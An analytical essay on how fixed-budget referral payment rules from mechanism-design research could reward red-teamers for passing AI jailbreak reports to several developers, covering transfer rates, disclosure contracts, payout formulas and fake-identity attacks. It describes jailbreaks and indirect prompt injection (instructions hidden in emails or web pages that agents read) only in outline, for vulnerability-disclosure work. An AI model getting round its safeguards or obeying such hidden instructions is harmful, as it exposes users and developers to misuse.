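# Paying red-teamers to pass on vulnerability reports: what referral payment schemes can and cannot achieve

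## The payment problem and the ideas needed to state it

A referral payment scheme rewards people for passing something on to people they know. Retailers can use one to spread an advert, survey teams to find respondents, and public-health programmes to get HIV self-test kits to the acquaintances of people already taking part. The organiser usually has a fixed sum to spend and wants the message or kit to spread as far as possible. Economists and computer scientists have worked out ways to divide this sum so that everyone who hears the message does best by telling everyone they know.

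The same idea might help with a problem in AI security. Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rely partly on outsiders to find weaknesses in them. A red-teamer is someone who tests an AI system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. Many red-teamers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards; a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. Some developers pay a bounty for a valid report, usually to the first person who submits it. This rewards finding a weakness but gives nobody a reason to tell the other people who need to know about it.

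### One report, one recipient

Suppose a red-teamer (the finder) discovers a jailbreak in one company's model and reports it to that company. The company may pay a bounty and fix its own safeguards. Several competitors' models probably have the same weakness, but nobody tells the competitors.

This can happen often only if flaws carry over from one model to another and reports stay where the finder first sent them. There is decent evidence for both, with some qualifications.

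*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes flaws shared across companies. It is a notice from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which takes in vulnerability reports and passes them to the companies concerned. One jailbreak got past the safeguards of eight services (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, MetaAI and MistralAI) with almost the same wording each time, and another worked on seven of the eight. DeepSeek disagreed, regarding the matter as an ordinary jailbreak, and its entry in the notice reads "Not Affected". Even with a professional intermediary, the companies heard at different times: five on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, which runs Grok, on 8 April, a month after the first five.

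The best measurements of how often attacks transfer between models come from a public red-teaming competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models. Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in an email, web page or code file that an AI agent reads while it works. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model tested, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5, though they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. So a flaw in a strong model probably affects nearly every other model, while a flaw in a weak one mostly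 affects other weak ones. These figures may be too high because, as Dziemian and colleagues point out, participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next.

A finder also can't safely assume that a jailbreak will work on other models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that success on a second model depends on how strong the jailbreak is against the first one and on how similarly the two models represent text internally. An outsider can rarely check that similarity for two commercial models, so without trying the jailbreak elsewhere, the finder can say little more than that it probably works there.

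It is harder to observe what happens to the report afterwards. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers either report nothing or tell only one developer when other firms are also affected. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found "little evidence" that AI developers share reports with competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly have the same vulnerability, and they suspect that competitive incentives are the reason. Eight of the 12 systems provide for some coordination between organisations, so the lack of sharing has more to do with what recipients do than with what their policies allow. The finder is left to notify the other organisations, and Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to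 Report Flaws, So We Built One* that notifying a dozen could take a day or more of filling in forms.

Shayne Longpre is an author of all three of those works, and two of them present a reporting tool that the same group built, so they are not three independent sources. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. After the prompt-injection competition, the organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models (those anyone can download). Only two government institutes, one British and one American, received all the attacks.

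Contracts are another obstacle to passing on reports. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, a finder can earn up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, but must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal any jailbreak outside the programme without consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who have both reported jailbreaks to developers, argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that such agreements leave it legally unclear whether a finder may tell a second developer. They note that Anthropic's newer, unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks is an exception, because it explicitly leaves researchers free to report the same jailbreak to other companies.

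Some developers have, however, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities with each other. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the member firms of this industry body, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made the agreement in March 2025, and it covers jailbreaks. The Forum's *Progress Update* confirms that the arrangement is voluntary. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the firms share, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the firms to publish this information. Independent red-teamers and smaller developers outside the Forum still have no such channel.

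### The terms

Paying people might get them to pass reports on. A funder, such as a group of developers or a foundation, would put up a fixed sum for the payments. Most of the vocabulary for such a scheme comes from *Maximal Information Propagation with Budgets* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which was written with adverts and questionnaires in mind.

The sponsor supplies the budget and starts the spread of information, but makes no strategic choices in the model. Everyone else belongs to a network, a diagram with a point for each person and an arrow from each person to anyone they can tell. A forward is one person passing the report to one contact. The forwarding pool, *B*, is the fixed sum for rewarding forwards. It is separate from any bounty, so a developer may pay the finder for the jailbreak while somebody else pays a colleague for passing it on.

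A payout rule takes the record of who told whom and assigns each person a reward. Chen and Li (2021), in *Maximal Information Propagation via Lotteries*, concisely define the conditions that people usually want such a rule to meet. A rule is budget-feasible if the rewards never add up to more than *B*, however many people take part. A stronger condition is a fully spent budget, which means the rewards always add up to exactly *B*. Willingness to take part (economists say "individual rationality") means that nobody's reward is below zero. This is a weak condition because the model leaves out the value of people's time, so a rule can meet it even if someone spends an afternoon forwarding reports and receives nothing.

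The remaining idea is the dominant strategy, a choice at least as good for a person as any other, whatever everyone else does. It is strictly dominant if it is always better. Shi and colleagues put this as a comparison between two networks. Take any network *G* and any person *i* in it. Delete some of that person's forwards, along with everybody whom the information can no longer reach, and call what remains *G′*. Forwarding to all contacts is dominant if

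reward of *i* in *G* ≥ reward of *i* in *G′*

for every network, every person and every set of deleted forwards. "For every network" is what covers the behaviour of the others, since whatever they do simply produces one network or another. Replace ≥ with > and forwarding is strictly dominant.

A sponsor who pays nobody anything meets the weak condition, because each person gets zero whether they tell all their contacts or none. This rule also stays within budget and leaves nobody out of pocket, but it gives nobody a reason to pass on a report. Chen and Li rule it out by counting a choice as weakly dominant only if it also does strictly better in at least one situation. The strict version is therefore the useful one for a sponsor who wants people to pass reports on.

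### Two payments that fail

The simplest offer is a fixed fee for everyone who takes part. If the sponsor has a pool of $1,000 and the fee is $50, twenty people use up the money and the twenty-first brings the total to $1,050. With a $5 fee, the total exceeds the pool at the 201st person. In general, a fee *f* exceeds a pool *B* once more than *B*/*f* people join. Since the sponsor cannot know beforehand how many will, no fixed fee is budget-feasible. Paying $50 per forward instead of per person has the same problem.

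Public health recruiters limit the cost of referrals by rationing them. *Mechanism Design for Public Health Referrals* (Neoh, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice as giving each participant a small fixed number of coupons, commonly three. This caps the cost of any one person's referrals, but the total can still grow quickly. If one person tells three people, those three tell nine, and those nine tell twenty-seven, there are 39 forwards, which come to $1,950 at $50 each. The paper's own model prevents overspending by reserving each participant's largest possible reward in advance and admitting no more people once the remaining money might not cover another. These rules keep spending within budget, but the coupon limit gives up the aim of telling everyone, since a red-teamer with ten contacts who need the report can tell only three of them.

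The other obvious offer is to divide the pool equally among everyone who takes part. The sponsor can never overspend, because *n* people receive *B*/*n* each and the total is always *B*. But each new participant reduces everyone else's reward. Suppose the sponsor tells four red-teamers, who would get $250 each. One of them, Ana, knows a fifth person who would hear of the report only from her. If she tells him, five people share the pool and her reward drops to $200. If she tells four such people, it drops to $125.

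Ana faces the same problem whatever her colleagues do. If her three colleagues have each told two people, ten people share the pool and she gets $100. Telling one more person reduces her share to about $91. Forwarding leaves her share unchanged only if the contact would have heard from somebody else anyway. Staying silent is therefore her dominant choice under an equal split. Shi and colleagues prove this in general by showing that leaving people out never increases *n*, and so never reduces *B*/*n*.

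It is tempting to blame the shared pot, but a small example from Chen and Li suggests otherwise. Replace the equal split with a lottery in which one participant, drawn at random, wins the whole pool. With four people Ana has a 25% chance, worth $250 on average, exactly as before. Now let her collect the prize if the winner is somebody she brought in. After she tells one person there are five tickets, and two of them pay out to her. Her chance rises to 40%, worth $400. The pot is still fixed and still shared. What has changed is that Ana now gets something back from the newcomer's share. (The newcomer, who gets nothing, has no reason to tell anyone further, so for a longer chain Ana has to leave him part of the prize.)

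### The question and the short answer

The payment problem is whether any payout rule can meet three conditions in every network: the rewards never exceed *B*, nobody's reward is negative, and each person earns more by telling all their contacts than by leaving any out, whatever the others do.

In the basic model, a sponsor can divide a fixed pool of money so that people have a reason to pass information on. Shi and colleagues prove this with a rule that gives people at different distances from the sponsor separate shares of the pool, so that a newcomer does not draw on the same share as the person who told them. A more elaborate rule also always spends the whole pool, if the sponsor starts by telling at least two people. Shi and colleagues want this for uses such as social welfare payments, where all the money has to be paid out. A sponsor of vulnerability reports could presumably keep what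 is left over.

The proofs rely on assumptions that suit advertising. An advertiser has the message from the start, wants as many people as possible to see it, and does not much care who they are. With a vulnerability report, the sponsor may not know there is anything to circulate until the finder reports it. Forwarding also takes time, which the model does not account for. A colleague who hears early may submit the report first and collect the bounty. Each careless forward also makes an unrepaired jailbreak more dangerous, so reaching as many people as possible is the wrong goal.

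Another difficulty, which Chen and Li note, is that a participant can gain under the 2019 rule by inventing extra people. In *Sybil-Proof Mechanism for Information Propagation with Budgets*, Zheng, Ge and colleagues (2024) later designed a rule that resists this, but it is for crowdsourcing tasks that the sponsor can describe in advance, and a sponsor cannot do that for a jailbreak nobody has found yet.

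Applying any of this to red-teaming is therefore inference. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a model or a trial of paid forwarding for AI vulnerability reports. The nearest experiments on red-teamers' pay are in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, a draft by Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025). They recruited 521 people for one online experiment and 554 for another, asked them to make a small language model produce harassing text, and paid some of them extra for replies unlike any seen before. The bonus did increase novelty, but it also made harassing replies harder to get, and it improved results per euro in only one of the two experiments. Red-teamers evidently respond to the details of a payment rule, though not always as its designer hopes. But both experiments paid for findings, and neither gave participants anyone to forward a report to.

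The evidence on paying for referrals comes from other fields. Neoh and colleagues cite earlier work on HIV self-testing in which rewards for verified tests brought in more contacts, including people who had never tested before, than handing out kits without payment. That is encouraging, but it may not carry over to vulnerability reports, because a test kit is useful to the person who receives it and does little harm if it reaches the wrong person.

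## A payout rule that makes forwarding the best choice

An equal split of the pool discourages forwarding because every newcomer takes money from the person who told them. Shi and colleagues give two rules that avoid this. The first, a "simple starter mechanism", sets money aside for newcomers in advance. The second funds the newcomer's payment from the shares of other people who are as close to the sponsor as the person forwarding the report. This second rule is harder to follow, but it pays out the whole pool.

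### What the rule has to achieve

Both rules use a record of who told whom. In the model, this record is a network that starts at the sponsor, with an arrow from Ana to Ben if Ana told Ben, and the arrows never form a loop. Each person's layer is the fewest arrows needed to reach them from the sponsor, so the first layer is everyone the sponsor told directly, the second is everyone else who heard from someone in the first, and so on.

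Shi and colleagues call their main requirement propagation incentive compatibility. It is the earlier comparison between *G* and *G′*, and the strong version replaces ≥ with >.

This differs a little from the usual test for a dominant strategy, in which one person changes their choice while everyone else's stays the same. If neither Ana nor anyone else tells Ben, he can't act, and neither can the people he would have told. *Mechanism Design Powered by Social Interactions* (Zhao, 2021) describes this as a key challenge in designing such rules. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms Over Graphs* (Liu, Wu and colleagues) studies a buyer purchasing items from sellers in a network, and it adjusts its definition for the same reason, so that when a seller stays silent, the list of other participants changes along with that seller's choice. A payout rule therefore has to protect Ana against everything that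 follows from her forwarding the report, including what people she has never met do with it.

### A separate share for each layer

Under the starter rule, the sponsor picks a number β between 0 and 1 and gives each layer a fixed share of the pool:

share of layer *l* = β^(*l* − 1) × (1 − β) × *B*

With β = ½, the first layer gets half the pool, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. The people in a layer then divide its share according to how many people each of them told. If person *i* told *n*ᵢ people, then

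reward of *i* = share of the layer × *f*(*n*ᵢ) ÷ (the sum of *f*(*n*ⱼ) over everyone *j* in the layer)

where *f* is any positive function that increases with *n*.

The idea comes from a 2009 contest to find ten red weather balloons across the United States. The winning team promised half of a reward to whoever found a balloon, half of what remained to the person who had invited the finder, and so on up the chain. The starter rule keeps the shrinking shares but pays people for telling others, whether or not anyone finds anything.

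Shi and colleagues work through a small case with a pool of 10, β = ½ and *f*(*n*) = *n*. The sponsor tells A and B, then A tells two people and B tells three. A and B split the first layer's share of 5 in the ratio 2 to 3, so A receives 2 and B receives 3. Only C tells anybody in the second layer, so C receives that layer's whole share of 2.5 and the others receive nothing. These payments total 7.5, and if the people C told go no further, the sponsor keeps the other 2.5.

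The rule stays within budget. After *L* layers, the payments add up to at most (1 − β^*L*) × *B*, which is less than *B* for any number of layers. The number of people in a layer doesn't affect this limit, because they divide a share that the sponsor has already fixed.

To see why forwarding pays, suppose Ana tells one more person. The newcomer is at least one step further from the sponsor than she is, so they cannot join her layer or any layer above it. The layer's share and the numbers of people her colleagues have told stay the same, while her own number goes up. If *x* is her *f*(*n*) and *F* is the total for her colleagues, she gets *x*/(*x* + *F*) of the layer's share, and this fraction rises as *x* rises. The newcomer's later choices affect only the lower layers, so they can't reduce Ana's reward.

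In the earlier example of four red-teamers and a $1,000 pool, Ana's three colleagues have each told two people. Under an equal split, Ana's share fell with each newcomer she told. Under the starter rule with β = ½ and *f*(*n*) = *n* + 1, the four share $500, and Ana gets $50 if she tells nobody, $125 if she tells two people and about $154 if she tells three.

Shi and colleagues add that if *f* is strictly increasing, the reward is too. This is true only if the layer has at least two people, because someone alone in a layer gets its whole share whether they tell one person or ten. Their example, *f*(*n*) = *n*, also breaks the condition that *f* be positive, because it gives zero to anyone who tells nobody. D and F tell nobody, so C gets 2.5 for telling one person and would get the same for telling two. With *f*(*n*) = *n* + 1, C would get 1.25 for telling one person and 1.50 for telling two,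 and D and F would each get something for taking part.

The rule also pays for duplicates, because it counts everyone Ana told, including people who had already heard from someone else. That suits an advertiser who doesn't mind repetition, but a sponsor of vulnerability reports gains little from a second copy.

β determines how far down the network the money goes. From a pool of $1,000, β = 0.5 gives the first four layers $500, $250, $125 and $62.50, and leaves $62.50 unpaid. With β = 0.8, they get $200, $160, $128 and $102.40. People in the fourth layer have more to gain, but if the report stops there, the sponsor still holds $409.60.

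Shi and colleagues object that their starter rule leaves money unspent and that a layer's share doesn't depend on how much its members do. If two people in the first layer each tell two others, each gets half of the layer's share. If each tells four others, they still get half each. Ana gains by telling more people than her colleagues do, but the layer as a whole gains nothing from reaching more people.

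### Taking the newcomer's money from the rest of the layer

The second rule has no fixed shares. It starts by giving all the money to the first layer and then moves some of it each time somebody forwards the report:

1. The sponsor divides the pool equally among the people in the first layer. Each person's part is a provisional balance, which may shrink later.
2. When someone tells a newcomer, everybody else in the forwarder's layer gives up a fraction α of their current balance.
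3. The forwarder keeps a fraction β of the money collected, and nobody can take this away later. The remaining 1 − β becomes the newcomer's balance.
4. When the first layer has finished, the second layer repeats the process with its own balances, and so on down the network.

β has a new meaning in this rule. It is now the forwarder's part of the money collected from colleagues.

In Shi and colleagues' example, the pool is 30 and α and β are both 0.2. The sponsor tells A, B and C, who start with 10 each. A tells D, and then B tells E.

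| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 10 | – | – | 30 |
| After A tells D | 10.8 | 8 | 8 | 3.2 | – | 30 |
| After B tells E | 8.8 | 8.72 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 2.88 | 30 |

When A tells D, B and C give up 2 each. A keeps 0.8 of this 4, and D receives the other 3.2. When B tells E, A gives up 2, which is a fifth of the original 10 and leaves the 0.8 untouched. C gives up 1.6, a fifth of the remaining 8. B keeps 0.72 of this 3.6, and E receives the other 2.88.

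C has told nobody and has lost 3.6. Telling someone now would still help, though it would not bring that money back. A and B each have a balance of 8 left, so C would collect 3.2 from them, keep 0.64 and finish with 7.04 instead of 6.4.

In general, a forward earns the forwarder

α × β × (the total of everyone else's balances in the layer)

which is positive as long as there is somebody else in the layer. A full proof has to rule out two ways in which Ana might still lose by forwarding.

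The first is that one forward reduces what she earns from the others, because it leaves her colleagues with less for her to draw on. But with the extra forward, she collects a fraction α of a colleague's balance at once, while each of her later collections from that colleague shrinks by the same fraction. Those later collections could never add up to the whole balance, so she always loses less than she gains. Shi and colleagues leave this step out of their proof, but the result holds.

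The second danger is that the people she tells might take money from her. The rule prevents this by taking the money for their referrals from their own layer. Suppose D tells another person, G. E gives up a fifth of 2.88, or about 0.58, of which D keeps 0.12 and G receives 0.46. The rewards of A, B and C do not change. Shi and colleagues conclude that telling every contact is each person's unique dominant strategy.

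The rule pays participants the whole pool because each forward only moves money between them. The forwarder and the newcomer receive whatever the colleagues give up, so the total is 30 on every line of the table. People in the last layer tell nobody new, so they keep their balances as final payments.

But the payments for forwarding are small and shrink quickly with distance from the sponsor. A earned 0.8 for telling D, but D earned only 0.12 for telling G. With a $1,000 pool, four people in the first layer and the same settings, Ana's first forward would earn her $30 and the newcomer $120. Setting β at 0.5 would give each of them $75. Ana would then have a stronger reason to forward, but the second layer would have less money to reward its own forwards.

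The first layer's total payout also falls as the report spreads, from 30 to 23.92 in this example, so its members would earn more if they could all agree to tell nobody.

Participants also can't know in advance what a forward will earn, because that depends on how much their colleagues have already forwarded. Neoh and colleagues avoid this uncertainty in their model of HIV-test referrals. Each participant chooses a contract that fixes the reward for every possible number of successful referrals, whatever other participants do. However, the programme may have to reserve money it never spends. Suppose someone will recruit two contacts with 90% probability and eight with 10% probability, and each success earns one unit. That person will ask for eight vouchers, since there is no penalty for unused ones, and the programme has to reserve eight units for an expected 2.6 referrals. The rule with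 moving balances reserves nothing for forwards that may never happen, but its participants bear the risk that a forward will earn less than they expected.

### An error in the printed formula

Anyone who wants to use the second rule should follow the step-by-step algorithm and not the formula printed for a layer's total reward. The formula is

layer total = (1 − β) × (sum of starting balances) + β × (sum of remaining balances)

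where the remaining balance is what each person has left after all their colleagues' forwards. In the example, the starting balances add up to 30 and the remaining ones to 8 + 8 + 6.4 = 22.4. The formula therefore gives 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 22.4 = 28.48. But the algorithm leaves A, B and C with 8.8 + 8.72 + 6.4 = 23.92.

The formula has β and 1 − β the wrong way round. Swapping them gives the correct result, 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 22.4 = 23.92. The proofs are unaffected because they depend on how the algorithm moves money, but a sponsor who relies on the formula could easily choose bad settings. In this example, the formula implies that the second layer gets 1.52, but the algorithm gives it 6.08, four times as much. The formula and the algorithm agree only when β is ½ or when nobody forwards anything.

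Shi and colleagues make a similar slip when they restate the starter rule as a repeated division of the remaining money. They replace β with β′ = β² − β + 1, which for β = ½ would give the first layer a quarter of the pool instead of half. Keeping β restores the original rule.

### Layers with only one person

The second rule rewards a forwarder with money from colleagues in the same layer, so it must be modified for cases where there is nobody to take money from, such as when everyone in the layer tells the same newcomer. Suppose Ana and Ben have $100 each and both know Chloe, and α and β are both 0.2. If only Ana tells Chloe, Ben gives up $20, of which Ana keeps $4 and Chloe receives $16. If both tell her, the modified rule divides α by the number of people who told her, so Ana and Ben each give up $10 and Chloe receives $20.

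| | Ben tells Chloe | Ben stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana tells Chloe | Ana $90, Ben $90 | Ana $104, Ben $80 |
| Ana stays silent | Ana $80, Ben $104 | Ana $100, Ben $100 |

Ana gets more money by telling Chloe, whatever Ben does. She gets $90 instead of $80 if Ben also tells Chloe, and $104 instead of $100 if he doesn't.

Suppose Chloe is the only person in the second layer and wants to tell Dan. Since she has no colleagues in her layer to charge, the repaired rule takes the money from the nearest layer above with at least two people who can pay. That layer is Ana and Ben, who each give up 5%, half the earlier rate. This comes to $4.50 each, and of the $9 total, Chloe keeps $1.80 and Dan receives $7.20. If Dan is also alone in his layer and tells somebody, the rate halves again.

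The halving is there to protect Ana from regretting that she told Chloe. If *N* people told Chloe, the amounts taken from Ana along a single chain add up to at most

(α/*N*) × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) × her balance = (2α/*N*) × her balance

Since *N* is at least 2, this is at most α times her balance, or $20 in the example. She would have lost that $20 anyway if she had stayed silent and Ben had told Chloe.

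But this argument allows for only one newcomer at each step. If Chloe told three people, each would take 5% of what Ana had left, and Ana would lose about $22.84 in total. Silence would probably have cost her more as well, because the same newcomers would have needed money from someone, so the result may still hold. The printed proof doesn't establish it. Shi and colleagues also claim only the weak property for the repaired rule: forwarding never reduces a person's reward, but it need not raise it. (Their own illustration of the repair starts three people on 15 each from a budget of 30, so its figures don't add up.)

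If the sponsor starts with a single contact, no rule that always spends the whole pool can make forwarding earn that person more than silence. Suppose the sponsor tells only Ana. If she tells nobody, she is the only participant, so the rule must pay her all of *B*. If she tells others, the payments still add up to *B* and none is negative, so she gets at most *B*. To make forwarding even as good as silence for her, the rule must pay her all of *B* in both cases, which leaves nothing for anyone after her.

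Other models have the same limit. In Chen and Li's lottery, if the sponsor has only one contact, that contact is certain to win the prize whether or not they invite anyone else. In Zhao's two-person example, the first person can earn *x* alone and the second adds nothing. An equal split would leave the first person with *x*/2, so she invites the second only if she still gets at least *x*.

Liu and colleagues show how expensive this can be for a buyer. They put the sellers in a line, so that the buyer can reach the others only through the first. The first seller could hide the rest and demand the whole budget for her own item. To get her to tell the others about the buyer, the buyer has to let her earn just as much by doing so. This uses up so much of the budget that the buyer may get only one item when the same money could have bought *n*. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming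 that each item costs very little compared with the budget and that the buyer knows an upper limit on the number of sellers.

The sponsor of vulnerability reports can solve this most simply by telling at least two people at the start. If that isn't possible, the sponsor can keep some of the money. The rule designed by Zheng and colleagues does this by counting the sponsor as an extra participant whose portion passes down to later layers. Their settings are a pool of 100, a contribution of 10 from each person, a virtual contribution of 20 from the sponsor, and a fifth of each newcomer's portion for whoever invited them. A lone contact then gets 33.3 for telling nobody, or 36.7 for telling one person, in which case 50 remains unspent.

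A similar change would work for the starter rule, though Shi and colleagues don't propose it. The sponsor adds a constant, such as 1, to the total that each person's *f*(*n*) is divided by. With *f*(*n*) = *n* + 1 and $500 for the first layer, a lone contact gets $250 for telling nobody, about $333 for telling one person and $400 for telling three. The earlier proof still holds, because adding the constant has the same effect as adding a colleague who never tells anyone.

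### Forwarding without delay

A rule can reward forwarding and still give people a reason to wait. If each person gained from forwarding only after someone else had forwarded, nobody would start. Shi and colleagues therefore add a condition they call time efficiency, which requires that forwarding later never increases a person's reward.

Their second rule meets this condition if the sponsor processes newcomers in the order in which they arrive. A forward earns a fraction of the colleagues' balances, and those balances only shrink as other people forward. In the example with a pool of 30, A earned 0.8 for forwarding first, B earned 0.72 for forwarding second, and C would earn 0.64 for forwarding third. If A had waited until after B, A would have earned 0.72 and B 0.8. Waiting therefore never raises a payment, and it lowers the payment if someone else forwards in the meantime. *Fair Incentives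 for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games* (Ge, Zhang and Zhao, 2025), a later paper by two of the same researchers and a colleague, studies rewards for arriving early in other kinds of cooperative game.

The sponsor needs reliable arrival times for this rule, since participants would gain by backdating their forwards. The rule would also pay less to a red-teamer who spent an hour checking that a jailbreak works or that a contact is trustworthy, even though the sponsor may prefer those checks to a faster report.

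### What the proofs take for granted

The results depend on five assumptions, some stated by Shi and colleagues and others built into their model.

- The sponsor has the information at the start. Neither rule pays the finder of a jailbreak for discovering it or for handing it to the sponsor.
- Forwarding is free. The proofs show that telling one more person raises a reward, or at least doesn't lower it, but a gain of one cent would satisfy them. If a forward takes half an hour of someone's time, a reward like D's 0.12 may not be worth having.
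- The sponsor sees every forward. Both rules need the full record of who told whom, whereas red-teamers may talk in private. A newcomer has a reason to confirm that they heard the report, because this brings them a balance under the second rule, but they may have little reason to name the right person as their source.
- Every identity belongs to a different real person. The starter rule counts an invented contact just like a real one, and Shi and colleagues leave the problem of fake identities open.
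- Wider spread is always better. A sponsor who wants to limit the spread could pay only for forwards to people on an approved list, and the proofs would then apply to the network of approved people. But this would only withhold payment for other forwards, and somebody who wanted to pass the jailbreak to an outsider could still do so.

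## Fake identities and agreements to stay silent

The rule with moving balances is easy to cheat because it pays both the person who forwards a report and the newcomer who receives it. In the example with a pool of 30, A starts with 10. If A tells D and B and C stay silent, A finishes with 10.8 and D gets 3.2. But if D is just an email address that A set up, A collects both amounts and finishes with 14, even though the report has reached nobody new.

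Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Each further invented contact takes another fifth of what B and C have left, so after ten invented contacts A holds about 27.9 of the 30. B and C can do the same. If A, B and C each invent one person, in that order, they finish with 10.4, 10 and 9.6, which is roughly where they started. The sponsor has then paid 30 for a report that never went beyond the first layer.

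The starter rule has the same weakness. In the earlier example with a $1,000 pool, Ana told nobody and got $50, while her three colleagues told two people each. If she invented twenty contacts, she would get $350. The invented contacts would also collect about $192 of the second layer's $250 if the six real people in that layer told nobody.

### Why exact protection leaves nothing to pay for forwarding

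It would be natural to look for a cleverer formula, but Zheng and colleagues prove that none exists if the sponsor can't tell real newcomers from invented ones. Let *r*₁ be what a participant earns without inviting a certain newcomer, *r*₂ what the same participant earns after inviting them, and *r*ⱼ what the newcomer earns. Two conditions have to hold:

- Forwarding must be at least as good as silence, so *r*₁ ≤ *r*₂.
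- Inventing the newcomer must bring no gain, so *r*₁ ≥ *r*₂ + *r*ⱼ.

The same three numbers must meet both conditions, because the record looks identical whether the newcomer is real or not. Since no reward is below zero, both conditions can hold only if *r*ⱼ = 0 and *r*₁ = *r*₂, which means the inviter gains nothing by inviting and the newcomer earns nothing by joining. In the example above, *r*₁ is 10, *r*₂ is 10.8 and *r*ⱼ is 3.2, so the second condition would require 10 to be at least 14.

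The argument also works if A invents a branch of people instead of one person. So in a network where each person hears from only one other, a fully protected rule can pay only the sponsor's direct contacts and can't pay them more for telling anyone.

Zheng and colleagues give a rule of this kind. It divides the pool equally among the sponsor's direct contacts and gives everybody else nothing. With $1,000 and four contacts, each gets $250 whether they tell ten people or none. Fakes further down are useless, and forwarding is still a dominant strategy in the weak sense, but so is silence. (The sponsor also has to be sure that its four contacts are four different people, since anyone on the list twice would collect two shares.)

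This result applies to a sponsor who sees only the record of who told whom. A sponsor who can check identities, or measure something that people can't increase by inventing names, is in a better position.

### Paying for measured work

Zheng and colleagues' Propagation Reward Distribution Mechanism is for crowdsourcing tasks, such as labelling pictures, where the sponsor can measure how much work each participant does. Someone who can label ten pictures can still label only ten after inventing five fake participants, and has to divide those ten labels among six names.

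The rule has two settings. The sponsor's virtual contribution, or virtual capacity (*c*ₛ), holds money back for later layers. The other setting, β, is here the fraction of a newcomer's portion, from 0 to ½, that goes to whoever invited them.

In the contribution phase, the sponsor works down the network one layer at a time. For layer *k*, let *C*ₖ be the virtual capacity plus the contributions of everyone in that layer and the layers above it, and let *B*ₖ be the money still available. Each person in the layer gets a weight:

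weight of *i* = (contribution of *i* ÷ *C*ₖ) × *B*ₖ

Whatever the layer doesn't use passes to the next one. In the propagation phase, everyone below the first layer keeps 1 − β of their weight and gives the rest to the people in the layer above who invited them. Multiple inviters split it in proportion to their own contributions.

In Zheng and colleagues' example, the pool is 100, the virtual capacity is 20, β is 0.2, and eight people contribute 10 each. For the first layer, *C*₁ is 20 + 30 = 50, so each of its three members has a weight of 10/50 × 100 = 20, which leaves 40. For the second layer, *C*₂ is 80 and each member's weight is 10/80 × 40 = 5, which leaves 25. For the third layer, *C*₃ is 100 and each member's weight is 10/100 × 25 = 2.5.

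| Person | Layer | Invited by | Weight | Hands over | Receives | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | sponsor | 20 | – | 2 | 22 |
| 2 | 1 | sponsor | 20 | – | 0.5 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 1 | sponsor | 20 | – | 0.5 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | – | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 and 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | – | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | – | 2 |

The rewards add up to 80, and the sponsor keeps 20. The unspent fraction always equals the virtual capacity divided by total contributions, including the virtual one. It shrinks as more people work, and would fall to 2% if participants contributed 980 units in total.

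Forwarding earns a person slightly more under this rule. Person 1 gets 22 after inviting both 4 and 5, and would get about 21.1 after inviting only 5.

Suppose person 1 invents a ninth participant in the second layer and credits half of the ten units to that name. Person 1 and the invented participant get about 16.1 between them, well below 22, because work further from the sponsor counts for less. Inventing someone in the same layer changes nothing, since weights within a layer are proportional to contributions.

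Zheng and colleagues illustrate the protection against fake identities with person 1, who has no inviter to pay. The protection is weaker for people lower down. Person 7, for example, has to pass a fifth of 2.5 to person 4, which leaves 2. If person 7 invents someone in a fourth layer and credits nearly all the work to that name, most of the fifth goes back to person 7, who ends up with about 2.2 under the rule.

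The rule limits the gains from faking but doesn't remove them. Zheng and colleagues prove that a faker always gets less than 1/(1 − β) times the honest reward, which is 1.25 times for β = 0.2 and twice for β = 0.5. Setting β to zero removes any gain from faking, but then nobody earns anything by inviting people. The conflict between preventing fakes and rewarding invitations remains, but the sponsor can now choose a point between the two extremes.

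The bound depends on what the paper calls a majority assumption. No person's capacity may exceed

(√(1/(1 − β)) − 1) × (everyone else's contributions in the same layer and above, plus *c*ₛ)

For β = 0.2, the first factor is about 0.118. In the paper's example, this allows a contribution of at most 4.7 units from someone in the first layer and 8.3 from someone in the second, but they all contribute 10. The proof that faking gains at most 25% therefore doesn't cover six of the eight people in the example, though the limit may still hold for them.

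The sponsor could bring them under it by raising the virtual capacity to 65, but this would leave about 45 of the 100 unspent. Setting β to ½ would also work, but the guarantee would then allow a faker to nearly double their reward.

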